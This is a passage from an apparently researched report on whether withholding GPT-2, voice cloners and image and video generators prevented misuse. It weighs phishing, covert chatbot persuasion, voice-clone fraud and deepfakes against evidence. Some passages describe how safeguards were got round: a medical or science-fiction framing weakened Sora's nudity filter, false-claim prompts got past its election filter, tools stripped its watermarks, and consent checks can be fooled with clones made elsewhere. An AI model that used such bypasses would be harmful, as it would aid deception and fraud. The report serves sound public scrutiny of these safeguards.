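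Weiss had used the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI never withheld. Holding back the larger versions therefore gave no protection against this misuse, and restricting GPT-3 came too late to prevent it. Schneier on Security's *Grassroots Bot Campaigns Are Coming* (2021) noted that a different program had already fooled the Medicaid administrators by the time OpenAI was limiting access to GPT-3. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, which are small puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors and that Google already offered for free.

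In a later experiment, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not tell the forum's users. The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 "deltas", the mark a user gives to a comment that has changed their view, or about one for every thirteen comments. According to the forum's moderators, one account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The experiment ended early. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the tactics the accounts used.

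Convincing impersonation is therefore possible in a real forum, though this one was unusually favourable because its members had asked for counterarguments. Both cases come from researchers who wanted to make a point, and they don't show how many others do the same thing secretly. There is even less evidence about automated abuse. Many people receive threats online, but victims can rarely tell whether a person wrote them.

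### Spam and phishing

Machine-written text is more obviously useful for phishing than for any other misuse. Sending a generic message to a million people takes little effort, but the message is easy to spot. One that mentions the victim's employer and latest project works better but takes time to write, and a language model removes much of that work.

In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues had language models look up 101 volunteers online and write each a tailored phishing email. Volunteers clicked the link in 54% of the fully automated emails, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% of ordinary phishing emails. Each group had only about 25 people, so the percentages could easily be off by ten points or more, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The models matched the experts at a small fraction of the cost, which is the kind of added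 harm that OpenAI had failed to demonstrate in 2019.

National statistics are mixed. The FBI's internet crime centre received about 324,000 complaints of phishing and similar tricks in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, and about 193,000 in 2024. Over the same period, reported losses from all internet crime rose from $6.9 billion to $16.6 billion. The fall in complaints could mean fewer attacks, better email filters, or messages so convincing that victims never recognised them as phishing. Investment fraud accounts for much of the rise in losses, and the figures don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. Language models have very probably made some fraud cheaper to commit and more convincing, but nobody has a good estimate of how much money people have lost as a result.

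### Whether it changes minds

People feared machine-written fake news because they thought it would change what readers believe. By 2026 researchers had tested this directly, and their results seem to contradict each other.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the political experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something else. The human persuaders included 56 top competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, been paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the comparison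 group, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than they did.

The models' advantage seems to have come from the amount of text they produced. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

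The last experiment involved real money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. (The first version of the paper reported nearly three times.)

Most of these effects faded. When researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

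In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

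The experiments are compatible because AI models argue very well when people listen to the whole argument, which they seldom do in ordinary life. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Their result mainly concerns chatbots that slip in opinions, a method available only to whoever controls the chatbot, while OpenAI's 2019 warning was about outsiders writing fake articles and posts. An effect of one percentage point could still matter in a close election if the company controlling a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users used this method on purpose.

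In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks cheap text hasn't made persuasion nearly free because the hard part is getting someone's attention, which still costs money. He cites an estimate that an AI campaign would pay $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary methods. He also reports a study of more than 42,000 people in which conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages. The fake articles that worried OpenAI in 2019 were single messages, the less persuasive of the two forms.

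*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models persuaded people better than standard campaign advertisements, which may be weak competition. Campaigns therefore have good reason to use AI. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if the technology were as powerful in life as in the laboratory, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Covert persuasion is hard to detect, so this lack of evidence is weaker than it would be for a more visible harm. But it does count against the larger fears, since every campaign and intelligence agency has had access to such models for years.

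### The right harms, or simply wrong?

Jack Clark, who had defended the decision on GPT-2 as OpenAI's policy director, reviewed it five years later, after leaving to co-found Anthropic. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that everything on OpenAI's 2019 list had happened, though mostly much later and with much better systems, and that it had so far mattered less than he expected. He considered the most disruptive use to be one OpenAI had not listed, the low-grade text that people mass-produce to make money online.

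He thought the lab had gone wrong by imagining what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model, since few groups, even among intelligence agencies, have that much skill. Misuse spread once tools like ChatGPT were simple enough for anyone to use. He also regretted that OpenAI had warned of impersonation without running an experiment on it, whereas its study of fake news articles had given people something to examine.

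Clark suspected that the slow release had backfired, because people built their own versions to prove OpenAI wrong. Grover and OpenGPT-2 partly support him, but several companies that could have published large models in 2019 held back because OpenAI had. His point about cost is stronger, because nobody can keep control of something that gets more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. He estimated that a model that might have cost $100,000 to train in 2019 would cost $250 to $500 in 2024.

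OpenAI later went further than Clark. In a March 2025 post, it attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap, so the lab could only practise for it in advance. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes Miles Brundage's reply that "none of it" rested on such a belief, and that releasing GPT-2 in steps was already the gradual approach OpenAI now recommended. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the company, was harsher, calling the post an excuse to release products without making sure they were safe.

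If OpenAI's claim was that GPT-2 itself would cause serious harm in 2019, there is a strong case that it was wrong. Nobody has found a substantial campaign that used GPT-2, even though Weiss showed that the publicly available version was already good enough for one. OpenAI's list of harms holds up better as a forecast about text generators in general. Content farms and personalised phishing exist, and fake people can win arguments in real forums. The list is weakest on the scale of harm it implied. The documented harm is mostly fraud and nuisance, and there is little sign so far that machine-written text has changed the course of an election.

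OpenAI was right about text generators in general, but that did not justify withholding GPT-2 for nine months. Most of the harm came from models that appeared years later, long after others had caught up with GPT-2. The delay could have helped only if people had used it to prepare, but government websites were still accepting Weiss's machine-written comments in its last two weeks.

Clark had also concluded that forecasters are bad at judging how severe a harm will be, and that strong claims need strong evidence. Two years later, in *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) called the first results from Hackenburg and colleagues "definitive" and wrote that whoever controls such AI could change society. Three months after that, the follow-up found most of the effect gone.

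## 2023 to 2026: Voice cloning tools that were held back while others were sold

A voice cloner takes a short recording of a person and reads out any text in that person's voice, so it can be used to impersonate someone the listener knows. Between January 2023 and the middle of 2024, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each announced a voice cloner but did not release it to the public. During the same period, smaller companies sold similar tools for a few dollars or gave them away.

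### How a few seconds of speech become a voice

Microsoft's VALL-E, described in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), works much like a text generator. A compression program converts each second of speech into 75 sets of eight numerical codes, so a three-second sample becomes 1,800 codes. VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech by more than 7,000 people to predict the next codes from the earlier ones and the text. To clone a voice, the user supplies a three-second sample and a new text. The model continues the codes as if the same person had kept talking, and the compression program turns them back into sound. The model needs no extra training for a new voice, and it also copies the speaker's mood and the echo of the room. OpenAI's Voice Engine instead starts from random noise and refines it step by step until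 it resembles how the speaker would say the text.

### What the three companies announced

The VALL-E paper named two dangers, "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker", and suggested that someone could build a detector for the model's output. It did not estimate the harm. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Microsoft had not released the model because of the potential for misuse.

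In 2024 Microsoft announced a successor, VALL-E 2. On its *VALL-E Family* page, the company called the model "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to put it into a product or widen public access. The page mentions the same two dangers but does not directly give them as the reason. The headline of Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* said scientists thought the model too dangerous to release. As with GPT-2, the press made a stronger claim than the developer had.

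Meta was more explicit about its reason. Meta AI's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) presented a model that could imitate a voice from two seconds of audio and speak six languages. Meta withheld the model and its code "because of the potential risks of misuse", though The Independent noted that it did not point to specific harms. Meta published a paper on the method and described a detector that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech. A month later it published the weights of its text generator Llama 2, so it apparently thought cloned voices called for more caution than text.

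OpenAI gave the fullest account of the three. Its *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (29 March 2024) introduced Voice Engine, which needed a 15-second sample to clone a voice. The company wrote that imitating people's voices carried serious risks, especially in an election year, and that it was "choosing to preview but not widely release this technology at this time".

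According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company built Voice Engine in late 2022 and started showing it to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023. In September 2023 it used the model to give ChatGPT its spoken voices, and in November it sold developers access to six preset voices recorded with professional actors. So OpenAI was earning money from the model and withheld only the ability to copy a voice of the user's choice.

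OpenAI let a small group of partners use its voice cloning tool. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using the audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Partners had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also put a hidden watermark in the audio so that it could trace a recording to its source.

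### What OpenAI asked others to do

OpenAI also used the preview to ask society to prepare. It wanted banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and governments to explore ways to protect people's voices. It also called for public education about deceptive AI content and faster work on tracing where a recording comes from.

OpenAI's request to banks is the easiest to follow up. Some banks check callers against a "voiceprint", a stored record of how the customer sounds. In February 2023 the Vice reporter Joseph Cox got into his own account at a British bank with a clone of his voice, so the weakness had been public for 13 months when OpenAI raised it. On 22 July 2025, nearly 16 months after the request, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference at the US Federal Reserve that some institutions apparently still accepted voiceprints, though he did not have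 a count. Banker & Tradesman (2025) quotes him as calling this "a crazy thing to still be doing", since AI had "fully defeated" the method.

Policymakers had begun to act on voice cloning before OpenAI asked them to. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, ruled that existing limits on automated calls also covered AI voices. In March, eight days before the public preview of Voice Engine, Tennessee passed a law protecting people's voices from unauthorised copying, largely at the urging of its music industry. Neither can have been a response to the preview, though policymakers who had seen the private demonstrations may have taken the subject more seriously.

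Tracing cloned audio is a poor defence against phone scams. A watermark helps only if the scammer's tool adds one, and someone who answers a call from what sounds like a sobbing relative cannot check for it.

### What anyone could already get

ElevenLabs, a start-up founded by former Google and Palantir employees, opened a public test version of its voice cloner in January 2023. The company asked users for at least a minute of clean audio to clone a voice. Within days, 4chan users were posting clips of celebrity voices uttering racist and homophobic slurs, according to AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023). Vice described one clip in which a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" and said it could trace any clip to the account that made it.

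The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) reports that ElevenLabs responded on 1 February with plans to stop free users from creating custom voices, ban accounts reported for harmful content, and launch a tool to detect AI-generated audio. Cloning a voice now required a small payment. In 2024, while OpenAI was withholding Voice Engine, a journalist at GZERO Media cloned his own voice with a $22 ElevenLabs plan.

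People who did not want to deal with a company could download a voice cloning model instead. In 2022 the engineer James Betker released Tortoise, which was slow but often convincing. YourTTS, whose makers had published its weights, was good enough by early 2023 for Wang and colleagues to use it as the baseline for their own system. In September 2023 the start-up Coqui published XTTS, which needed only a few seconds of speech. Coqui closed a few months later, but people could still download and run its model, and no one was left to police how they used it.

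The withheld models were better than the free ones, at least at first. Wang and colleagues asked listeners to rate, on a five-point scale, how closely each clone resembled the real speaker. On audiobook recordings, VALL-E beat YourTTS by 0.93 points. On a second set of recordings with more varied accents, VALL-E scored 3.81 and YourTTS 3.70, while real recordings of the same people scored 4.29. YourTTS had an advantage in the second test because it had trained on 49 of the 60 speakers. These are Microsoft's own tests, but they suggest that releasing VALL-E in January 2023 would have given the public something new.

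VALL-E's lead lasted less than four weeks if ElevenLabs counts as an equal, though ElevenLabs needed a minute of audio and VALL-E needed only three seconds. Needing a full minute hardly matters when the target is a politician with hours of speeches online, but it might protect somebody whose only public recording is a voicemail greeting. If an equal tool has to work from a few seconds of audio, the lead probably lasted about eight months, until XTTS appeared.

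Voicebox had a lead of about three months by the stricter standard and none by the looser one. Voice Engine had no lead by either standard, because when OpenAI announced it, ElevenLabs had been offering voice cloning to the public for 14 months and XTTS had been free to download for six. Voice Engine may have sounded better than its rivals, but OpenAI did not compare them in its announcement.

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022, shortly before ElevenLabs opened its voice cloner to everyone. A public warning at that point would have reached banks before the first wave of misuse, but by the time OpenAI gave one, people could already buy tools that posed the same danger.

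### Whether listeners can tell

The companies' claim about what their tools could do has held up well. In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested listeners with clones made by ElevenLabs. People who heard a real recording and a clone of the same speaker judged the two voices to belong to the same person about 80% of the time. When they had to say whether a voice was artificial, they correctly identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time, not far above chance. In a 2023 experiment by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, 529 listeners spotted artificial speech 73% of the time. The tests used different methods, so the lower figure is not by itself proof that clones had improved.

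Participants in such experiments know that some of the voices are fake, and they can listen calmly. Scam victims usually have neither advantage, and a phone line hides small flaws. But the participants were judging strangers' voices. A mother might notice that a clone of her son uses words he never would, although a short, frightening call would give her little chance to.

### The robocall and the false officials

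The best-known political case happened two months before OpenAI's preview. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant working for a rival Democrat, had paid a magician to make the recording. The magician told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. He used ElevenLabs, which had tightened its rules nearly a year earlier.

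Kramer said he had wanted to show how dangerous the technology was. He was fined $6 million, according to NBC Miami. In June 2025, a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate, and there is no good evidence that the call changed turnout. But the call showed that one person with almost no budget could imitate a president to thousands of people.

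Impersonators later targeted a few selected people. In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April someone had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials to get into the recipients' accounts. Many of the targets were current or former officials themselves. In June someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress over the messaging app Signal, and left voice messages for at least two of them. US officials described the attempt as unsuccessful.

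These cases show that both opportunists and more purposeful attackers will use cloned voices. The added harm is hard to judge, because a good human mimic could have recorded the Biden call, and impostors fooled officials by text and email long before they had AI. But cloning requires no rare talent and works for any voice, so attackers can imitate members of an ordinary family as easily as a president.

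### What the fraud figures leave out

The latest official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). In 2025 the bureau's internet crime centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses from all complaints. This was the first of these reports to count AI separately, so there is no earlier year to compare it with.

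The report gives no total for voice cloning, and most of the $893 million has no clear connection to it. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, and the FBI's figure covers both chatbots that hold thousands of conversations at once and faked voices and videos of celebrities. Business email fraud linked to AI cost another $30 million, which includes both cloned voices and machine-written emails.

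The closest figure is for "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025, or about one dollar in every 4,000 reported lost to internet crime. This is far less than the attention the scam gets would suggest.

The true figure could well be higher, and the FBI itself has cautioned that its AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A complaint counts only if the victim mentions AI, and victims do not recognise a good clone as AI. Many fraud victims also never report the crime. Other errors inflate the figure. Callers were pretending to be grandchildren in jail long before voice cloning, often crying or blaming a bad line, and a victim who has read about AI may now assume the voice was cloned.

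According to the FBI, losses to criminals posing as government officials rose from $208 million in 2024 to $413 million in 2025 among people aged 60 and over. Cheap voice cloning might have contributed, but of the $798 million that people of all ages lost this way in 2025, only $7 million came from complaints that mentioned AI. The figures don't show whether AI had little to do with the increase or hardly any of the victims knew that it did.

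The companies were right that people would misuse voice cloning, and the misuse has harmed people. Official records do not show that cloned voices have become a leading source of fraud losses, but they are not detailed enough to rule it out.

### Did holding back set a norm?

The case against the companies' restraint is that a scammer in 2024 who could not use Voice Engine could use ElevenLabs or XTTS instead. Altman made a similar point about the technology at the Federal Reserve in 2025. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI fraud crisis 'very soon'* quotes his prediction that "some bad actor is going to release it", though respectable companies had by then been selling it for two and a half years.

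Even so, OpenAI probably spared some victims by not adding voice cloning to ChatGPT, though it is impossible to say how many. ChatGPT had around 100 million weekly users in late 2023, far more than any voice start-up. A free cloning button would have reached a great many people who were never going to look for a specialist tool, and some of them would have used it to harass a classmate or an ex-partner.

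A more ambitious defence is that the large companies taught the industry to be careful. OpenAI's later conduct gives this some support. It never opened Voice Engine's cloning feature to the general public. The Decoder later reported, while developers could still use only preset voices, that newer audio models appeared to have replaced Voice Engine. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to Custom Voices, but only for "eligible customers" who went through OpenAI's sales staff.

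As of autumn 2026, OpenAI still lets only approved customers copy a real person's voice from a recording, though any paying developer can have it create a new voice from a written description. The speaker must read out a fixed sentence of consent in a voice that matches the sample, and each organisation can make at most 20 such voices. OpenAI has thus moved from withholding voice cloning to selling it under trusted access, with much the same consent rule it set for its partners in 2024.

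Google has adopted a similar rule. Constantin reported in September that Google's new speech models can copy a voice from 30 seconds of audio after a consent check (*Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*, 2026). The largest companies do seem to share a norm of getting the speaker's consent first, but none of them still treats voice cloning as too dangerous to sell.

The withheld releases probably did not create even this norm. The audio-editing company Descript was asking for spoken consent years before OpenAI's preview. ElevenLabs was responding to its own bad publicity, both when it tightened its rules after the misuse on 4chan and when it began to block clones of leading election candidates after the Biden call. In 2019 several developers explicitly followed OpenAI's schedule for GPT-2, but there is no comparable evidence that a voice company delayed a product because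 Microsoft, Meta or OpenAI had. A start-up that sold only voice cloning could hardly have afforded to delay its product.

Microsoft also departed from a policy of withholding in August 2025, when it published the weights of VibeVoice, a speech model that could imitate a voice from a sample. It removed the code within weeks because people had used the model in ways the company had not intended, but others had already copied the code.

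The norm was also weak among companies selling voice cloning. In March 2025, a year after OpenAI's preview, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six commercial services failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to copy the voice. Thomas Claburn of The Register reported that four of the six companies let people open an account with just a name and an email address. Cloning a voice was free on four of the services and cost $1 on Resemble AI and $5 on ElevenLabs.

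Resemble AI required the speaker to record live, but the testers got round this by playing a recording from a computer. Only Descript's spoken consent statement was hard for them to get round. According to NBC Miami, the main way to fake such a statement is to clone the voice with another company's service. OpenAI's and Google's consent checks have the same weakness, because a clone made with a service that only asks users to tick a box could read out the required sentence.

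## 2022 to 2026: Image and video generators held back, then released

Image and video generators can copy a person's face as easily as voice cloners copy a voice, and they can also show events that never happened. In spring 2022 OpenAI and Google each announced an image generator but let few outsiders use it, and over the next two years Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did much the same with video. Anyone can now make such pictures and videos, so most of the developers' warnings can now be fairly checked against what happened.

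Most of these systems are diffusion models, which learn by removing noise that the developer has added to captioned pictures. Like OpenAI's Voice Engine, they generate output by starting from random noise and refining it step by step, but they are guided by the user's description. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes the same method for video. Sora works on many frames at once, so a person who walks behind a tree looks the same when they come out.

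### Still images in 2022

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. It warned that people could use such a tool for harassment, disinformation and sexual images. It had removed explicit pictures from the training data, and it tried to block realistic images of real people's faces. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then admitted 1,000 people a week from its waiting list.

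Google announced Imagen on 23 May 2022. In Google's own comparison, people preferred its pictures to DALL-E 2's, but the company released neither the code nor a public demonstration. It cited possible misuse. It also cited the training data, some of which came from a web collection known to contain pornography and racist slurs, so Imagen might produce offensive pictures even for users who meant no harm.

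Stability AI, a London start-up, ended both leads on 22 August by publishing Stable Diffusion. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted that the release included the weights and that the model could run on most recent consumer hardware. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) wrote that the difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) said the model worked much like DALL-E 2 but lacked its filters against pictures of public figures. The licence prohibited harmful uses, but nobody could enforce that ban on a private computer.

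If Stable Diffusion counts as their equal, DALL-E 2's lead lasted 138 days and Imagen's lasted 91. OpenAI dropped its waiting list on 28 September, 37 days after Stable Diffusion came out. By 3 November more than 3 million people were using DALL-E, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Google waited much longer, building a successor, Imagen 2, into its free chatbot in February 2024.

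### Video systems that outsiders could not try

Meta announced Make-A-Video on 29 September 2022, the day after OpenAI dropped the waiting list, and Google followed with Imagen Video on 5 October. Both made silent clips a few seconds long from a written description. Meta said it hoped to open the technology to the public eventually. Google said it could filter out much of the violent and explicit material but not the social stereotypes, and that it would not release the model until it had dealt with these problems.

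About eight months later, in June 2023, the New York company Runway released a comparable generator, Gen-2, to the public. Its clips still had distorted hands and faces that shifted, and few people would have taken them for real footage.

Microsoft's VASA-1 was a more serious tool for impersonation. It turned one photograph of a person and a voice recording into a video of that person speaking, with matching lip movements and expressions. Microsoft's researchers presented it in April 2024, when it could produce up to 40 frames a second on a desktop computer with a single graphics card, fast enough for a live video call. Microsoft wrote that it would release no demonstration, product or further technical details until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly, which was close to a permanent refusal because nobody can be certain of that.

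Fraudsters already had other tools. In January 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. In June researchers at Fudan University and the Chinese company Baidu published the weights of Hallo, which could do much the same thing as VASA-1, though too slowly for a live call. VASA-1's lead was therefore about two months for recorded video and longer for live impersonation.

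### Sora, from preview to closure

OpenAI previewed Sora on 15 February 2024 with clips of up to a minute that looked far better than anything the public could make. It gave access to safety testers and some artists, and said it would take several safety steps before putting Sora into its products. Sora was still unfinished, and OpenAI later told US senators that it had shown the model at that point to share its research progress.

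Rivals roughly caught up in about four months. Luma AI, a Californian start-up, opened its video generator, Dream Machine, to everyone in June 2024, although its clips lasted only five seconds.

On 26 November some of the artists with early access put a page online that let anyone use Sora. They complained that OpenAI was using about 300 artists as unpaid testers and for publicity, and that it required its approval before they could share their work. OpenAI suspended the artists' access after about three hours. The weights never left OpenAI's computers, so the company could cut off access at once, although people often call the incident a leak.

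OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users on 9 December 2024, nearly ten months after the preview. Videos could last up to 20 seconds. OpenAI said in *Sora is here* that Sora was not yet available in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, and that the company would at first limit uploads of pictures of people.

Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025. It could generate speech and sound effects, and it came with an app in which people could scroll through each other's videos. Access was by invitation at first. According to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*, the app passed a million downloads, reportedly faster than ChatGPT had, but by January 2026 it had fallen out of the top 100 in the US App Store.

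On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app and website shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the service that other companies' software used. In October The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported a possible return. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) that OpenAI was discussing passing Sora to a start-up that makes AI video tools for film-makers, in return for shares. Sora's former head, Bill Peebles, co-founded the start-up. According to the article, the two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get Sora's weights.

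### Which safeguards held

Before releasing Sora in 2024, OpenAI had testers in nine countries try to make it produce forbidden videos. The testers generated more than 15,000 videos in total and found, for example, that a medical or science-fiction setting weakened the filter against erotic content until OpenAI added further protection. In OpenAI's own tests, the finished system blocked 97.6% of about 200 requests for nudity and suggestive content. In a set of about 500 artificial requests, a filter for deceptive election content caught 98% of the bad ones.

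An outside test of Sora 2 had very different results. NewsGuard, the company that counts machine-written news sites, asked Sora 2 for videos of 20 false claims that had circulated online between 24 September and 10 October 2025. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) report in *OpenAI’s Sora* that the model made realistic videos for 16 of them, or 80%. Five of the claims had come from Russian disinformation operations. With so few claims, the percentage is rough, and a different set could easily have given 60% or 90%.

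The two results are compatible because the tests used different models and different kinds of request. OpenAI tested its filter on the kind of request it was built to catch. A false news story often contains nothing forbidden. For example, a video of a protest that would be harmless in a drama becomes deceptive when a caption says it happened yesterday, and the filter has no access to the caption. OpenAI admitted this in 2024, writing that it was "not practical nor advisable to prevent every form of contextually problematic content".

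The filters also failed on material that was plainly forbidden. OpenAI's *Sora 2* described automatic scans of frames and speech for violence and self-harm. But the campaign group Ekō reported in *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content* that its researchers opened accounts as teenagers and got videos of school shootings, drug abuse and self-harm within a few clicks. Examples like these don't show how often the filters failed.

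Filters can't catch every deceptive video, so much depended on labels. OpenAI put a visible watermark on Sora's videos in 2024, but let paying users download them without it because artists had found it got in the way of their work. OpenAI was stricter with Sora 2. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised that every video would have a visible watermark at launch, as well as hidden data in the file to record where it came from. Free tools for removing the watermark appeared within days. The hidden data was little more effective. When the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin.

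Chatbots also gave little help to people who asked whether a video was real. NewsGuard gave Sora videos without watermarks to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, which comes from the same company as Sora. The chatbots failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of cases, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026).

OpenAI's third promise was that people would control their own likeness. Users could record themselves as a "character" and decide who could put it in a video, and the company said it would block other depictions of public figures, but this did not cover the dead. OECD's *OpenAI's Sora Sparks Deepfake Crisis and Emotional Harm* (2025) records that within two weeks of the launch, users were making videos of dead celebrities that horrified the celebrities' families. OpenAI then blocked videos of Martin Luther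 King Jr. at his estate's request. Living actors also appeared in videos without their consent, and MPR News (2025) reported that Hollywood's leading talent agencies had raised the alarm.

OpenAI later relaxed the rule on likenesses. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, users could upload photos of friends and family if they declared that they had those people's consent. Consumer Reports had criticised voice cloning companies for this kind of tick-box promise. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* dates OpenAI's document to 23 March 2026, the day before OpenAI announced the closure.

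### Safety, cost or an unfinished product

Competition probably hurried OpenAI's release of DALL-E 2, but doesn't fully explain the decision. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported that OpenAI said it had opened access slowly because of safety concerns. OpenAI (2022) attributed the removal of the waitlist to stronger filters and better detection of misuse. Most of the expansion was under way before Stable Diffusion came out, so this explanation was probably not just an excuse for reacting to a rival. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) shows that on 20 July the company began inviting a million people and selling them credits. By then it was confident enough in its filters, or in its computing capacity, to admit far more users.

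OpenAI seems to have held Sora back for reasons of both safety and cost. At launch it limited uploads of people's pictures, and cost can't explain that limit because a video of a real person costs no more to make than a video of a bear. But the version it released, Sora Turbo, was also much faster than the one it had previewed, which suggests safety wasn't the only concern. Speed matters when millions of people want videos and each one takes a lot of computing.

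While Sora was being held back, OpenAI's executives cited both safety and computing demands. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal in March 2024 that the company would not release anything if it wasn't confident about how it might affect elections, and that Sora was much more expensive to run than DALL-E. In October, another executive, Kevin Weil, said the company needed to improve the model, get safety and impersonation right, and find enough computing power. OpenAI released Sora 34 days after the US presidential election, which is consistent with Murati's concern about elections but doesn't prove that it caused the delay.

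Sora's closure in 2026 is good evidence of how much cost mattered. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cited the company's focus and growing demand for computing, and did not mention misuse. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) also described the closure as a business decision about an unprofitable product. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, adds that OpenAI was also winding down a $1 billion deal with Disney. If computing costs could close a product that was already public, they could also have delayed its release two years earlier.

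VASA-1 is the most likely of these models to have been withheld mainly for safety, because it runs on one graphics card and so was not too expensive to release. Microsoft may instead have had no product to put it in, or have feared for its reputation. The 2022 video systems are harder to judge because their clips were short and flawed, so Meta and Google might have withheld them even if nobody could have misused them.

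### What happened once anyone could use them

Of the dangers developers named, sexual images of real people have done the clearest harm. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models added considerably to this risk, and the problem has since grown. Using surveys of children in 11 countries, UNICEF estimated in February 2026 that people had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children in those countries into sexual deepfakes within a year. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, found 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

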